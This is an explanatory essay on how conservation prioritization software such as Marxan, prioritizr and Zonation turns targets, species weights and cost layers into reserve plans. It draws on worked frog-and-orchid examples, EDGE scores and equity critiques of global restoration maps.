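When the budget is fixed and too small, the planner has to choose how to fall short, and the developers list several ways of doing so in prioritizr's *objectives*. Maximum coverage includes at least one instance of as many features as the budget allows. Another objective meets as many targets as possible. The tutorial, whose budget of 100 million Australian dollars left 18 classes of vegetation short, uses a third, which keeps the total shortfall across all features as small as it can. On the land prices and a 50% target, the three give different answers for the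 frogs and orchids:

| Objective | Budget of 7 | Budget of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum coverage | C | C |
| Most targets met | A or B | A and B |
| Smallest total shortfall | C | A and B |

Maximum coverage includes every species but ignores how much protection each one gets. With a budget of 9, it still selects only C and leaves 2 unspent, because A and B cover no additional species. Maximizing the number of targets met concentrates the losses. With a budget of 7, one species gets everything it needs and the other gets nothing. Minimizing the total shortfall instead gives each species 30% and meets neither target. An agency that reports its progress as the number of targets met would look worse for choosing that plan.

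Maximum coverage also counts every feature equally unless the planner adds weights, because prioritizr's *add max cover objective* sets every weight to 1 by default. Before version 3, the same command used a very different formula, which the developers have moved to another command. Rerunning an old script in version 3 or later could therefore produce a different plan even if the planner changed no numbers.

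### Ranking without targets

Zonation needs no targets. It starts with the whole region protected and removes grid cells one at a time, always choosing the cell whose loss would do the least harm, until none remain. The cells removed last rank highest, and the planner can choose to protect the top 10%, the top 30% or as much as the budget allows. In *Novel methods for spatial prioritization with applications in conservation, land use planning*, Moilanen, Lehtinen and colleagues (2022) see this as the main contrast with target-based planning, because the result emerges from the data and a few general rules.

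One of the program's rules defines harm, and it largely determines which species bear the losses. For each species, the program divides the share of the original range that lies in the cell by the share of the range that remains. A cell with 10% of a species' original range counts as 0.1 at the start, but as 0.5 once only 20% of the range is left. The program multiplies the result by the species' weight, if the planner has set one.

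The core-area rule then takes the largest of these numbers across all species, so a cell that matters greatly to any one species is kept even if it matters little to the rest.

The additive benefit rule measures the harm to each species as a drop in its value, w × sᶻ, and adds up these drops across all species. Here w is the species' weight, s is the share of its range that remains, and z is a number below 1. A given loss of range therefore lowers the value more when little is left, as in ecologists' species–area curves.

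If we ignore cost, the frogs and orchids illustrate the difference. The table gives harm as a percentage and uses a plain sum for the additive rule. The curve with z = 0.25 produces the same order.

| Rule and round | A | B | C | D | Site removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core-area, round 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | D |
| Core-area, round 2 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 | – | C |
| Additive, round 1 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 | D |
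| Additive, round 2 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 75 | – | A or B |

If an agency can protect two sites, the core-area rule selects A and B, which protects half of each species. The additive rule selects C and either A or B, which protects 80% of one species and 30% of the other. This raises the average from 50% to 55% but leaves one species with less protection than under the core-area rule. Whether that species is the frog or the orchid depends on how the program breaks the tie between A and B. If the agency can afford only one site, the additive rule is better for the worse-off species, because it selects C, which protects 30% of each. The core-area rule selects A or B and leaves one species with no protection.

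Moilanen and colleagues ranked land in the Greater Hunter region of New South Wales for 504 species and 20 threatened ecological communities. Within the top-ranked 25% of the area, the rules that did best on average, the additive benefit rule and a plain sum, did less well for the worst-off species and communities.

They also introduced a setting, p, that produces rules between these two. At p = 1 the program adds up the harms. As p grows, the hardest-hit species counts for more, until the rule becomes the core-area rule. They report that at p = 2 the average fell only slightly and the worst-off features gained a good deal. With the four sites, the agency gets C and one other site when p is below about 1.36, and A and B when it is above. In effect, p sets how much average protection a planner would give up to help the species that does worst, but someone who saw only the letter p in a settings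 file would probably not guess that.

The rules also favour some species over others before anyone sets a weight. According to *Zonation 5 Rules*, a one-page guide from SECAS, a conservation partnership in the south-eastern United States, the program first gives up cells from features that have larger distributions or have lost less so far, other things being equal.

A ranking can also look more exact than it is. Moilanen and colleagues ranked land in the Helsinki area, where asphalt and similar surfaces make up about 30% of the urban land. These surfaces all have the same low value for wildlife, but the map showed a north-south gradient across them because every cell must have a place in the order. The team now produces a second map that shows how far each cell could move up or down the ranking without an error of more than 2%.

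### Where the percentages come from

Marxan plans and minimum sets depend on the targets, and scientists disagree about who should set those targets. Svancara, Brannon and colleagues (2005), in *Policy-driven versus evidence-based conservation*, reviewed 222 targets from 159 articles. Critics had often faulted policy-driven targets for having no biological basis. Svancara and colleagues warned that such a minimal approach could cause unexpected species losses, and the obvious remedy would be to base targets on biological evidence.

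Wilhere (2008), in *The How-Much-Is-Enough Myth*, thought that this remedy concealed a choice of acceptable risk, and named the review among the works that fail to acknowledge the ethical side of the question. Reed Noss, a co-author of the review, had been more open in an earlier study of the Greater Yellowstone region, which used targets that the researchers "felt comfortable with". Wilhere credits those researchers with candour and says many others left the same kind of judgment unstated.

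The usual figures for acceptable risk are round enough to seem arbitrary. Biologists who estimate the smallest viable population typically ask for a 90% or 95% chance of survival. In an informal experiment, nearly all of about 1,250 college students chose one of the same two figures. Wilhere was unimpressed by the agreement because neither group had to bear the consequences of its choice.

Economists estimated that raising the northern spotted owl's chance of surviving 150 years from 90% to 91% would cost 1.4 billion dollars, and that raising it from 94% to 95% would cost 3.8 billion. Biologists can estimate the owl's chance of survival, but whether the increase from 94% to 95% is worth 3.8 billion depends on what else the money could do. Wilhere therefore wanted scientists to report results for a range of targets, including some that make conservation biologists uncomfortable.

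I find Wilhere's argument more convincing, but it does not answer a point made by Svancara and colleagues. A percentage that no biologist has checked may be far too low for some species, and calling every target a value judgment could make careless targets seem as good as careful ones.

Some targets are impossible from the start. The national criteria behind the New South Wales forest talks set a target of 15% of the area that each forest type covered before European settlement, but Ball noted that some types no longer covered that much. Marxan handles such targets by scaling up the penalty, R. If protecting everything that remains costs 100 and achieves half the target, R becomes 200, and every plan's score includes at least half of that penalty.

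The most influential percentage today is 30. Giakoumi and colleagues report that 196 countries have committed to protecting 30% of the planet by 2030. That figure refers to area, but a program needs a target for each feature, and protecting a given share of the area can protect a very different share of a feature. Sites A and C each make up a quarter of the four sites, but A contains no orchids, while C contains 30% of every feature. A planner who uses the treaty's 30% as the target for each species has made a decision that isn't in the treaty, though it may be a good one.

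### How far the settings move the plan

In the prioritizr tutorial, the cheapest solution with a 5% target and no existing parks in the plan took 72 of the 1,130 parcels and cost about 627 million Australian dollars. The 30% plan cost about twice as much on top of the existing parks, but it also kept those parks and excluded badly degraded parcels, so the higher target does not account for the whole difference.

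The tutorial asks readers to imagine that an expert recommended a 30% target, then tells them to set the target to 20%, and then gives code that sets it to 30%. This is only a slip in a teaching exercise, but the program would have run with either number.

The boundary multiplier can be wrong by a much larger amount. Serra-Sogas and colleagues stress that no value suits every region, yet a user who supplies boundary data but no multiplier gets the default of 1. In the manual's worked example, a sensible value was 0.0001, or 10,000 times smaller. The tutorial suggests values between 0.00001 and 0.01 for prioritizr and warns that too high a penalty fills the plan with parcels that aren't needed for any feature. Both recommend finding the value by trial.

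### "Targets are user defined"

The people who build these programs reply that the user sets the numbers. Serra-Sogas and colleagues write that "Targets are user defined" and should be well justified. They also insist that Marxan supports decisions but does not make them, and that nobody should present its output as the answer.

Users are largely responsible for the targets in a reserve-selection program. According to prioritizr's *Systematic Conservation Prioritization in R*, the software returns an error if a user omits targets from a problem that needs them. The same is true of the objective. It would be unfair to blame the software for a 30% target that a ministry entered.

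It is less convincing for the software's default values, such as feature weights of 1 and a boundary multiplier of 1. Users can change these, but only if they notice them, and the manual says they will almost never need to change many of the variables in Marxan's main settings file. The user is also usually a specialist in an agency. The residents who lose site C and the people who care about the orchid don't set any values, though the plan affects them more than the specialist.

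Even specialists cannot change a few of the judgments. Planners can ask Marxan to keep protected populations of a species some distance apart, so that one fire or cyclone cannot destroy them all. In Ball's version, the extra penalty was half the species' maximum penalty if it had only one suitable location, a fifth if it had two, and zero if it had three. Ball chose these fractions because they worked well in trials. The current version instead uses a curve with two constants, 7 and 0.2, which its developers also picked by experiment. How much worse one refuge is than two depends on how much risk is acceptable, much like the choice between 90% and 95%, but planners cannot set it in the input files.

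## How does a tool decide that one species counts for more than another?

Planners can give a higher weight to species they think matter more. Under Zonation's core-area rule, for example, losing 1% of the remaining range of a species with a weight of 2 counts as much as losing 2% for a species with a weight of 1.

Planners have to justify the weight they give each species, because the software cannot determine the right one. The main grounds are the species' risk of extinction, evolutionary distinctiveness, ecological role, cultural or economic worth, and legal status.

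### Extinction risk

The argument for favouring threatened species is that they may go extinct before anyone helps them. Planners usually take a species' extinction risk from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a worldwide network of governments and conservation bodies. The list covers more than 166,000 species, over 46,000 of them threatened, according to *Measuring trends in extinction risk* (Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues, 2025). Assessors assign each species a category based on its population size, rate of decline and range. From safest to most endangered, the main categories are Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. Species too little known to assess are listed as Data Deficient.

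Extinction risk measures how likely a species is to disappear, but not how bad that would be or whether money could prevent it. Some species are Critically Endangered because nobody has found a way to help them, but a tool that gives them a high weight will still favor allocating land to them.

The categories are also ranks, like the ratings on The Nature Conservancy's scoring scale, so they don't show how much more danger an Endangered species is in than a Vulnerable one. The IUCN does attach extinction probabilities to the three threatened categories, such as a 50% chance within 10 years for Critically Endangered. But a species can also qualify for a category through falling numbers or a small range, so using these probabilities for every species assumes that all the criteria for a category indicate the same risk.

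Mooers, Faith and Maddison (2008), in *Converting Endangered Species Categories to Probabilities of Extinction for Phylogenetic Conservation Prioritization*, compared several ways of turning the categories into probabilities. The table below shows three of them next to the 1-to-5 scale that some planners use as weights. The bottom row gives the number of Least Concern species that together weigh as much as one Critically Endangered species.

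| Category | Ladder | Risk doubles at each step | IUCN probabilities over 50 years | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least Concern | 1 | 0.025 | 0.00005 | 0.2 |
| Near Threatened | 2 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Vulnerable | 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Endangered | 4 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.9 |
| Critically Endangered | 5 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Least Concern species per Critically Endangered one | 5 | 16 | 19,400 | about 5 |

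All four columns keep the Red List's order. The pessimistic column is an arbitrary scale that Mooers and colleagues added for comparison. They also had to estimate the two lowest figures in the IUCN column because the IUCN sets none. Even so, a planner could defend either 16 or 19,400 by citing the same list.

The Red List Index, which tracks the average extinction risk of whole groups of species over time, uses a similar ladder. It usually scores the categories from 0 for Least Concern to 4 for Critically Endangered and 5 for Extinct. As *Tracking the rising extinction risk of sharks and rays* explains, a move from Least Concern to Near Threatened therefore affects the index as much as a move from Critically Endangered to Extinct. Butchart and colleagues acknowledge that the lower steps represent smaller increases in risk. They also describe an alternative with weights of 0.0005, 0.005,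 0.05 and 0.5 for Near Threatened through Critically Endangered, but the movements of Critically Endangered species largely determine its result. Most later versions of the index use equal steps so that it also responds to changes among safer species. That is a good reason for an index meant to detect trends, but it doesn't help decide how much land a Vulnerable frog should get compared with an Endangered one.

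### Evolutionary distinctiveness

Some species share most of their evolutionary history with close relatives, while others are the last of an old line. Biologists measure this difference on a tree of descent whose branch lengths represent millions of years. The phylogenetic diversity of a group is the total length of the branches that connect its members. In *The EDGE2 protocol*, Gumbs, Gray and colleagues (2023) argue that saving more of the tree should save more of the features that evolved along it, including some that may benefit people in future.

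Mooers and colleagues use a tree of four species. A and B share a branch of 10 million years, and each then has its own branch of 2 million years. C and D share a branch of only 2 million years, and each then has its own branch of 10 million years. The phylogenetic diversity of all four is 36 million years. If A dies out, 2 million years of history disappear. If B then dies out too, the total loss is 14 million years, because the branch they shared is also lost.

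In 2007 a team at the Zoological Society of London turned this idea into a priority list. Isaac, Turvey and colleagues (2007), in *Mammals on the EDGE*, divided each branch equally among the species descended from it. A and B therefore get 2 + 10/2 = 7 million years each, and C and D get 10 + 2/2 = 11. This number is the species' evolutionary distinctiveness, or ED. The EDGE score, short for Evolutionarily Distinct and Globally Endangered, combines it with the Red List category:

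*EDGE = ln(1 + ED) + GE × ln 2*

Global endangerment (GE) runs from 0 for Least Concern to 4 for Critically Endangered. The ruffed lemurs of Madagascar, counted as one Endangered species, had a GE of 3 and an evolutionary distinctiveness (ED) of 19.8, so their EDGE score was ln(1 + 19.8) + 3 × ln 2 = 5.11.

The formula lets a species' evolutionary distinctiveness (ED) make up for a lower risk of extinction. Each step toward extinction on the Red List adds as much to the score as doubling 1 + ED, because Isaac and colleagues assumed that each step doubles the risk. On their list of mammals, ten Critically Endangered species of gerbil, deer mouse and shrew ranked outside the top 1,000, which included 130 Near Threatened species.

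Critics object that species with few relatives may be relicts with little capacity to produce new species, and that conservationists should protect young, fast-branching groups instead. Isaac and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict which groups will diversify, and that species with low evolutionary distinctiveness (ED) tend to be in less danger, so the young groups should survive without special help. The first reply is much better, because in their own data the link between ED and Red List category explained less than 1% of the variation.

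Ranking species by EDGE score seems to protect evolutionary history. Redding and Mooers (2015), in *Ranking Mammal Species for Conservation*, found that saving the top EDGE mammals preserves more of the evolutionary tree than saving threatened species chosen at random, or those ranked highest by threat alone or distinctiveness alone. Whether to prioritize evolutionary history is a value judgment that this finding doesn't settle.

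The original formula ignored how safe a species' relatives are. If B is likely to die out, A matters more, because it may soon be the only survivor of their shared branch. The newer version, EDGE2, includes this by multiplying a species' own risk by the length of its own branch plus a part of each shared branch. That part is the branch's length times the probability that every other species on it dies out. Mooers and colleagues had already tested an equivalent formula on their four species, with two sets of risks:

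| Species | First risk | First score | Second risk | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 5.2 |

For C, the first score is 0.2 × (10 + 2 × 0.8) = 2.3. C rises from last place to second, even though its own risk doesn't change and both sets of risks put the species in the same order of danger. Mooers and colleagues had hoped that the tree would matter more than the conversion, and they recommended routine sensitivity analysis.

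The experts who agreed on EDGE2 still had to choose how to convert threat categories into extinction probabilities. Gumbs and colleagues call the original danger scores "arbitrary" and say "something had to be agreed in order to proceed". They took 0.97 for Critically Endangered from the 50-year IUCN column and halved it at each step down, as in 2007. Least Concern species therefore get about 0.06 instead of 0.00005. Taken literally, 0.06 would mean that about 460 of the world's 7,600 Least Concern bird species die out within 50 years. Mooers and colleagues had chosen their 100-year figure so that at most one of these species would die out in a century.

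Gumbs and colleagues expect later researchers to improve these numbers, and until then they want everyone to use the same ones so that lists remain comparable. That is sensible, but it also puts the same value judgment into wide use. According to *Global conservation status of the jawed vertebrate Tree of Life*, the same weightings underpin indicators in the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, the international agreement that contains the 30% goal.

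Of the 645 mammals that qualify for priority under the new method, EDGE2, only 357 also qualify under the old rules. Madagascar gained 44 priority species, mostly because so many lemurs are threatened at once, and Indonesia lost 8. The Zoological Society had funded projects on 34 mammals, whose median rank fell from 55 to 95.5. Most would still be eligible, but some might not have been funded at their lower ranks.

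### Ecological role, worth and law

A planner might favour species that others depend on. Bats pollinate plants, spread seeds and eat insect pests, so losing them could harm a forest and the farms around it. But a species' effect usually depends on its numbers. A million common bats eat far more insects than a hundred rare ones, so weighting by ecological role can direct protection to the species that need it least. Planners also can't easily predict whether another species would fill a lost species' role.

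Weighting species by cultural and economic worth takes account of the people who have to live with a plan and pay for it. A famous animal can also raise money for a whole forest. But it is hard to decide whose valuation to use, and famous species already have an advantage. Isaac and colleagues report that about three-quarters of conservation projects for particular mammals focus on large, charismatic ones, while nobody had proposed specific measures for 42 of their top 100 EDGE species.

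Weighting species by legal status lets planners rely on a public authority's decision instead of imposing their own preferences. But a legal class is a set of rules about what people may do to a species, so whoever turns it into a weight has to invent the number.

### Where recent studies got their numbers

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of potential suitable areas and conservation priority areas*, weighted species by legal status to rank land in the Greater and Lesser Khingan Mountains of north-east China. Six animals with first-class national protection, including the moose and the wolverine, received a weight of 2, while the lynx and the Eurasian otter, which have second-class protection, received 1. Zhang and colleagues give no reason for the weights other than legal class, which doesn't explain why the ratio is 2 rather than 1.5 or 10. On the global Red List the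 otter is Near Threatened and the moose Least Concern, so the 1-to-5 scale based on Red List category would give the otter more weight than the moose.

In *Habitat prioritization for bat conservation*, Le, Vuong and colleagues (2025) used that ladder for bats in Vietnam. They weighted species unequally to emphasize the urgency of protecting threatened ones, but for the specific weights they cited an earlier study. They state that a planner who cared more about pollination or evolutionary history could choose other weights, but they didn't run the plan with any others.

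The weights did little for the threatened bats. A plan covering 30% of the country protected enough range to meet the study's standard for 71 of the 81 species that Le and colleagues mapped, but for only one of the three threatened species.

In *Improving efficiency in conservation planning by modeling species‐specific responses to threat abatement*, Guerrero‐Pineda, Kroetz and colleagues (2026) came closest to justifying their numbers. They asked where in the Peruvian Amazon paying farmers to grow trees among their crops would help birds most. Each species first received a score based on its Red List category, rising in equal steps from 0 for Least Concern to 400 for Critically Endangered. The equal steps assume that moving a species by one category takes the same effort anywhere on the scale. This may well be false, but readers can dispute it because the paper states it openly.

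They then added a weight for how fast agriculture is expected to reduce each species. One version, whose stated aim was to help all the threatened and near-threatened birds, counted slow, rapid and very rapid declines equally. The other, whose stated aim was to help the birds that farming harms most, gave weight only to rapid and very rapid declines, which removed about 39 of the 52 species from consideration. Because the team ran both, readers can see that the second did almost nothing for the slowly declining birds.

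With a $10 million budget, the first version achieved 43% of the possible benefit, compared with 28% for ranking sites by species per dollar and 14% for counting species alone. Guerrero‐Pineda and colleagues measured that benefit with their own scores and weights, so the comparison shows that their method pursues its goal efficiently without establishing that the goal or the weights are right.

### Equal weights

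Giving every species a weight of 1 is itself a value judgment, and it treats a thriving species and a vanishing one as equally urgent. A planner may still choose equal weights because unequal ones are so hard to justify. There is also a reasonable case that each species has an equal claim to survive and that planners have no business ranking them.

Equal weighting also depends on where biologists draw the line between species. Isaac and colleagues note that two common definitions of a species give counts of primate species that differ by 50%. When biologists split the fork-marked lemur into four species, equal weighting would have quadrupled its total weight. Weighting by evolutionary distinctiveness (ED) would hardly have changed it, because each new species has an ED of 10.45, compared with 38.33 for the original.

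Taylor, Cadenhead and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the Design of a Conservation Reserve for a Critically Endangered Species*, tested what difference the weights make. They planned a larger reserve system in the mountain forests of Victoria, Australia, for the Critically Endangered Leadbeater's possum and three other species. They wrote that there is no best way to weight species, so they ran Zonation with its default equal weights and with two other scales. The table shows the percentage of each species' habitat value that the largest version of the reserve system would contain.

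| Weights for possum / greater glider and sooty owl / yellow-bellied glider | Leadbeater's possum | Greater glider | Yellow-bellied glider | Sooty owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 49.2 | 35.5 | 38.7 | 43.5 |
| 4 / 2 / 1 | 60.0 | 36.1 | 37.0 | 41.4 |
| 0.5 / 0.005 / 0.0005 | 61.5 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 40.0 |

Favouring the possum at all gave it 10.8 percentage points. Raising its advantage over the yellow-bellied glider from 4:1 to 1,000:1 added only 1.5 more. No other species lost more than 3.5 points here, and the greater glider gained slightly, although Taylor and colleagues call the trade-offs between species acute. The exact weights hardly mattered for these four animals, which live in the same forests. That might not hold for hundreds of species in different places, but anyone with the data can repeat the test.

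### Species that never get a weight

A weight only helps a species that is in the data. Le and colleagues had records of 116 bat species in Vietnam but mapped only the 81 with more than 20 records each. By their count, Vietnam has eight threatened bat species, but only three were among the 81, so no weight could have helped the other five.

Whole groups are missing in the same way. Kullberg, Di Minin and Moilanen (2019), in *Using key biodiversity areas to guide effective expansion*, set priorities for the world's protected areas with maps of 4,892 threatened mammals, birds and amphibians. Insects, plants and fungi had no influence on their main ranking. Guerrero‐Pineda and colleagues used only birds because no other group had complete data on how severely each threat affects each species. Birds can represent other wildlife fairly well in some landscapes, but a planner who relies on them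 alone in effect gives species in all other groups a weight of zero.

Even among well-studied groups, planners must decide what to do about Data Deficient species. Isaac and colleagues left out about 300 such mammals, though they thought many might be in serious danger. *Global priorities for national carnivore conservation under land use change* gives Data Deficient species a weight of 3, the same as Vulnerable ones. *The price of conserving avian phylogenetic diversity* gives Data Deficient birds the much lower risk of Near Threatened species, because earlier research suggested that most of them will end up in that category.

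EDGE2 puts poorly known but distinctive species on a separate list for research. The list includes 15 mammals, six of which would enter the top 100 if assessors found them to be Vulnerable or worse. This seems the fairest treatment because it keeps track of the species without guessing their extinction risk, though research doesn't protect any habitat in the meantime.

### What different publics put first

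All these schemes assume that species are the right things to count, but conservationists disagree about that. Supporters of "compassionate conservation" hold that planners have duties to individual animals and may not sacrifice some of them for the good of a population. Critics reply that this would make conservation ineffective. Conservationists also disagree about whether the needs of people in wildlife-rich areas should come before those of the wildlife.

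For *International disparities in conservation priorities*, Mutinhima, Sibanda and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,834 people in five rural, wildlife-rich areas of Kenya, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, in African cities, and in urban and rural parts of Britain and the United States. Respondents chose whose interests should come first when people's interests conflict with those of wild animals, and when the interests of individual animals conflict with those of groups of animals.

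People in rural Britain were the most inclined to put wild animals before people, and people in rural Tanzania the least. Urban Britons leaned most towards individual animals, while people around Kariba in Zimbabwe leaned most towards groups. City dwellers in Africa answered the question about people and animals much as Britons and Americans did, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries. However, the researchers reached these city dwellers online, and about three-quarters had been to college or university, so they may not represent African cities well.

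The rural African areas also differed more among themselves than the distant publics did. In Mau, a forest region of Kenya where the Ogiek people are in conflict with the wildlife service over access, respondents gave wild animals about as much priority as Britons and Americans did, which Mutinhima and colleagues found particularly surprising. A planner who assumed that all rural Africans put people first would have been wrong about Mau, but relying on opinion in London or New York would have misled them about most of the other areas.

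## How does a tool count the people who live or work in a place?

Reserve-selection programs have no entry for what residents think about wildlife. In most plans, people appear only in the cost layer. The program adds up the costs, so it treats a $1,000 loss to one family the same as a $10 loss to each of a hundred families.

*Identifying spatial priorities for protecting ecosystem services* lists the costs that planners consider, from land purchases and management to the number of people displaced, and stresses the need to identify who pays. The common measures differ a good deal on that point:

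| Cost measure | Whose loss it records | Whose loss it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Land price | The buyer of the land, often a conservation agency | Tenants, farm workers and people who use the land without owning it |
| Lost farm income | Farmers who sell crops or livestock | Families who eat what they grow, and people who gather firewood or wild food |
| Fishing effort | Fleets whose trips appear in the data | Small boats without trackers, and coastal communities that rely on the same fish |
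| Human-disturbance index, which combines signs such as roads, crops and buildings | Nobody's directly, because it measures pressure on nature | Herders, hunters and gatherers who leave few visible traces |

None of these measures puts a price on a burial ground or a sacred spring. Land that people use but never buy or sell can therefore have a cost of 0, even if it is the land its users would fight hardest to keep. Including it adds nothing to the plan's total cost, so the program will usually select it if it contains anything the plan still lacks. Planners can lock such a place out of the plan, but only if somebody has told them about it.

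Planners also have to decide whose losses to count. *Costs in conservation* describes this choice for the expansion of the Mbaracayu Forest Biosphere Reserve in Paraguay, which affects smallholders, local ranching businesses and multinational soybean producers. Researchers estimated each group's losses separately, and the layout of the new reserves depended on whose losses they counted. A planner who used only the total could let one soybean company's loss outweigh the losses of many smallholders.

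### Two households

If a new reserve would cost each of two households $500 a year, a cost layer in dollars shows the same value for both. One household runs a commercial farm and earns $50,000, so it loses 1% of its income and perhaps puts off replacing a machine. The other earns $1,000 from a single hectare, so it loses half its income and may have to take a child out of school.

Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more. In one common version of this assumption, well-being rises with the logarithm of income, and the poorer household suffers about 69 times as much harm. A different curve would give a different number, so a planner who corrects for income has to choose how strong the correction should be. A planner who makes no correction in effect treats the harm to both households as equal.

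The cost layer may not show the two losses as equal. If the poorer household would have eaten $300 worth of the lost crops and sold the rest, a map based on sales shows a loss of $200 on its land and $500 on the commercial farm. If both places contain the same species, the program selects the poorer household's land.

### Fishing fleets on the high seas

About two-thirds of the ocean lies outside any country's waters. Scientists have used planning programs to propose reserves there that would protect wildlife while disrupting fishing as little as possible, partly because global fishing data were available. In 2021, while governments were negotiating a treaty to protect wildlife in these waters, Chapman, Oestreich and colleagues asked in *Promoting equity in the use of algorithms for high seas conservation* whom the programs were optimizing for.

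Chapman and colleagues looked at which countries do the fishing and which hold contracts to explore the seabed for minerals. They found that the global data on these two industries represent only a small fraction of the parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Relatively few companies, under the flags of a few powerful countries, account for much of the activity.

A program that minimizes lost fishing on the high seas protects the interests of the fleets that fish there. An island state without a high-seas fleet does not appear in the cost layer, but the plan can still affect it. Fish move between the high seas and coastal waters, so heavy fishing offshore can leave fewer fish for coastal villages.

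Planners could change the objective, for instance by favouring reserves that send more fish into coastal waters. Chapman and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because the extra fish might feed coastal families or might only make exported seafood cheaper for middle-class consumers, mainly in North America and Asia. A formula that counts tonnes of fish gives both outcomes the same value.

Their evidence shows whose activities the data represent, but not how much a fairer plan would differ, because they didn't run one. The gap in the data still matters because nobody can compare the losses of fleets and villages when there are numbers only for the fleets.

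Chapman and colleagues would have planners keep the programs but involve coastal and Indigenous communities in setting the goals. They also recommend using local knowledge about species that travel between the high seas and the coast, with the communities' consent. They cite the fisheries agreement for the central Arctic Ocean as a partial precedent. Inuit representatives demanded a role after governments had left them out of earlier declarations, and the agreement set up a research programme that includes Indigenous knowledge, although it is still unclear how much influence that knowledge has.

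They also propose screening near-optimal solutions, plans that score almost as well as the best one but may choose different places. Planners would generate many of these, work out who gains and loses under each, and discuss them with the people affected. In the example with frogs and orchids, an agency willing to pay 9 instead of 7 for land could cut residents' loss of access by more than half.

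With screening, planners don't need to turn fairness into a single number before they start. But if the cost layer strongly favours the same fleets, all the plans close to the optimum may favour them too. Planners also have to decide how far from the optimum to look, which amounts to deciding how much fairness is worth.

### A map of the best places to restore

A similar dispute on land concerned a world map. In *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration*, Strassburg, Iribarrem and colleagues (2020) ranked farmland and pasture by the benefits of returning it to nature. They divided the land into about 5.6 million squares of roughly 2,500 hectares and estimated how much carbon each could store, how much restoring it would reduce the extinction risk of some 20,000 animal species, and what restoring it would cost.

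They found that restoring the best 15% of this land could prevent 60% of expected extinctions. It could also absorb 299 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 30% of the increase in the atmosphere since the Industrial Revolution. In simplified form, their formula was:

*score = (carbon weight × carbon + biodiversity weight × biodiversity) ÷ cost*

Strassburg and colleagues say that the balance between carbon and biodiversity is a subjective choice for decision-makers, and they tried ten weightings. But the cost also contains judgments about people. The formula divides by cost, so halving the cost of a square doubles its score.

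Most of the variation in cost comes from lost farm profit. Strassburg and colleagues estimated the sales value of 31 crops and beef over 40 years, discounted at 5% a year. They assumed that profit is 20% of sales everywhere, based on farms in the United States, Canada and some European countries, and acknowledged that real margins vary greatly.

They then added the cost of the restoration work. They started with $2,148 per hectare, the cost in Brazil's Atlantic Forest, and adjusted it for each country's farm wages and fertilizer prices, with wages making up 70%. In a country where farm wages are half of Brazil's and fertilizer costs the same, the work would cost about $1,400 per hectare, so low wages raise a country's priority.

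Suppose one hectare produces crops worth $1,000 a year and another produces $300, and restoring either would bring the same benefits. At constant prices, the lost profit over 40 years is about $3,430 for the first and $1,030 for the second. Adding the Brazilian figure for the work brings the totals to about $5,580 and $3,180. The less productive hectare scores about three-quarters higher, whether its yield is low because the soil is poor or because the farmer can't afford fertilizer.

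### What the critics said about the cost

Fleischman, Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people*, argued that policymakers should not use the maps in their current form. They asked who lives in the priority areas, who would pay for restoration and who gets to decide.

They gave four reasons why the cost layer understates the true cost. Commodity prices leave out much of what smallholders grow for themselves. Farmers without capital tend to harvest less of the crops that sell well, so their land looks cheap, and they often lack secure land rights or access to courts. Small farms may already support wildlife and store carbon, so restoring them would add less than the model assumes. Moving people and rewriting land rights would probably cost far more than the lost crops.

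Fleischman and colleagues' main example was the Indian state of Kerala, where 33 million people live and farmers grow many crops among trees. Strassburg's map marks most of Kerala as a priority. Fleischman and colleagues also noted that 295 million people live on land that an earlier study had identified as suitable for forest restoration. That number comes from a different map, so it gives only a rough idea of how many people Strassburg's priorities might affect.

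Kerala looks promising partly because of an assumption about carbon. Strassburg and colleagues assumed that all farmland and pasture stores 6 tonnes per hectare in its plants. Doelman and Stehfest (2022) challenged the resulting climate figures in *The risks of overstating the climate benefits of ecosystem restoration*. Farms with trees can hold much more, and Mongabay's *Who decides on priorities for ecosystem restoration* (2022) cites measurements from Indonesia that range from 37 to over 100 tonnes. On such farms, the assumption understates the carbon that farmers already store and exaggerates how much restoration would add.

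Schultz, Brockington and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing the equity implications of restoration priority maps*, tested where the burden would fall. Their team included six of the eight critics who had written about Kerala. They calculated how much of each country's farmland and pasture the map places in the top 15% worldwide:

| Country | Share of farmland and pasture in the top 15% |
|---|---|
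| Philippines | 96.7% |
| Nepal | 83.9% |
| Indonesia | 82.5% |
| Brazil | 16.7% |
| India | 12.6% |
| United States | 0.1% |
| Germany | less than 0.1% |

Countries had more top-priority land if they were poorer, more unequal and less able to feed their people. About 85% of the top-priority squares were in the tropics. Cheap land is only part of the reason, because tropical regions also have many species and store a lot of carbon, and they are also favoured in Strassburg's map without costs.

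The pattern also appeared within tropical countries. The squares that were darkest at night, a rough sign of little economic development, were about 15 percentage points more likely to be top priorities than the brightest. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that night lights are a poor guide to the wealth of rural households. The most crowded squares were about 10 points more likely to be top priorities than the emptiest, even though the formula does not include population.

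### How the mapmakers replied

Strassburg and colleagues wrote in their original paper that they had left out social equity, cultural priorities and land tenure, and that local and regional planners should deal with these. In their reply to Fleischman's group, which Mongabay quotes, they said they could not include such fine-scale concerns in a global analysis and that the maps were only "a starting point". They added that well-planned restoration can create jobs and strengthen communities. They also reran the carbon analysis at a finer scale, using 40 tonnes per hectare for mixed landscapes, and said the total stayed within their original margin of error.

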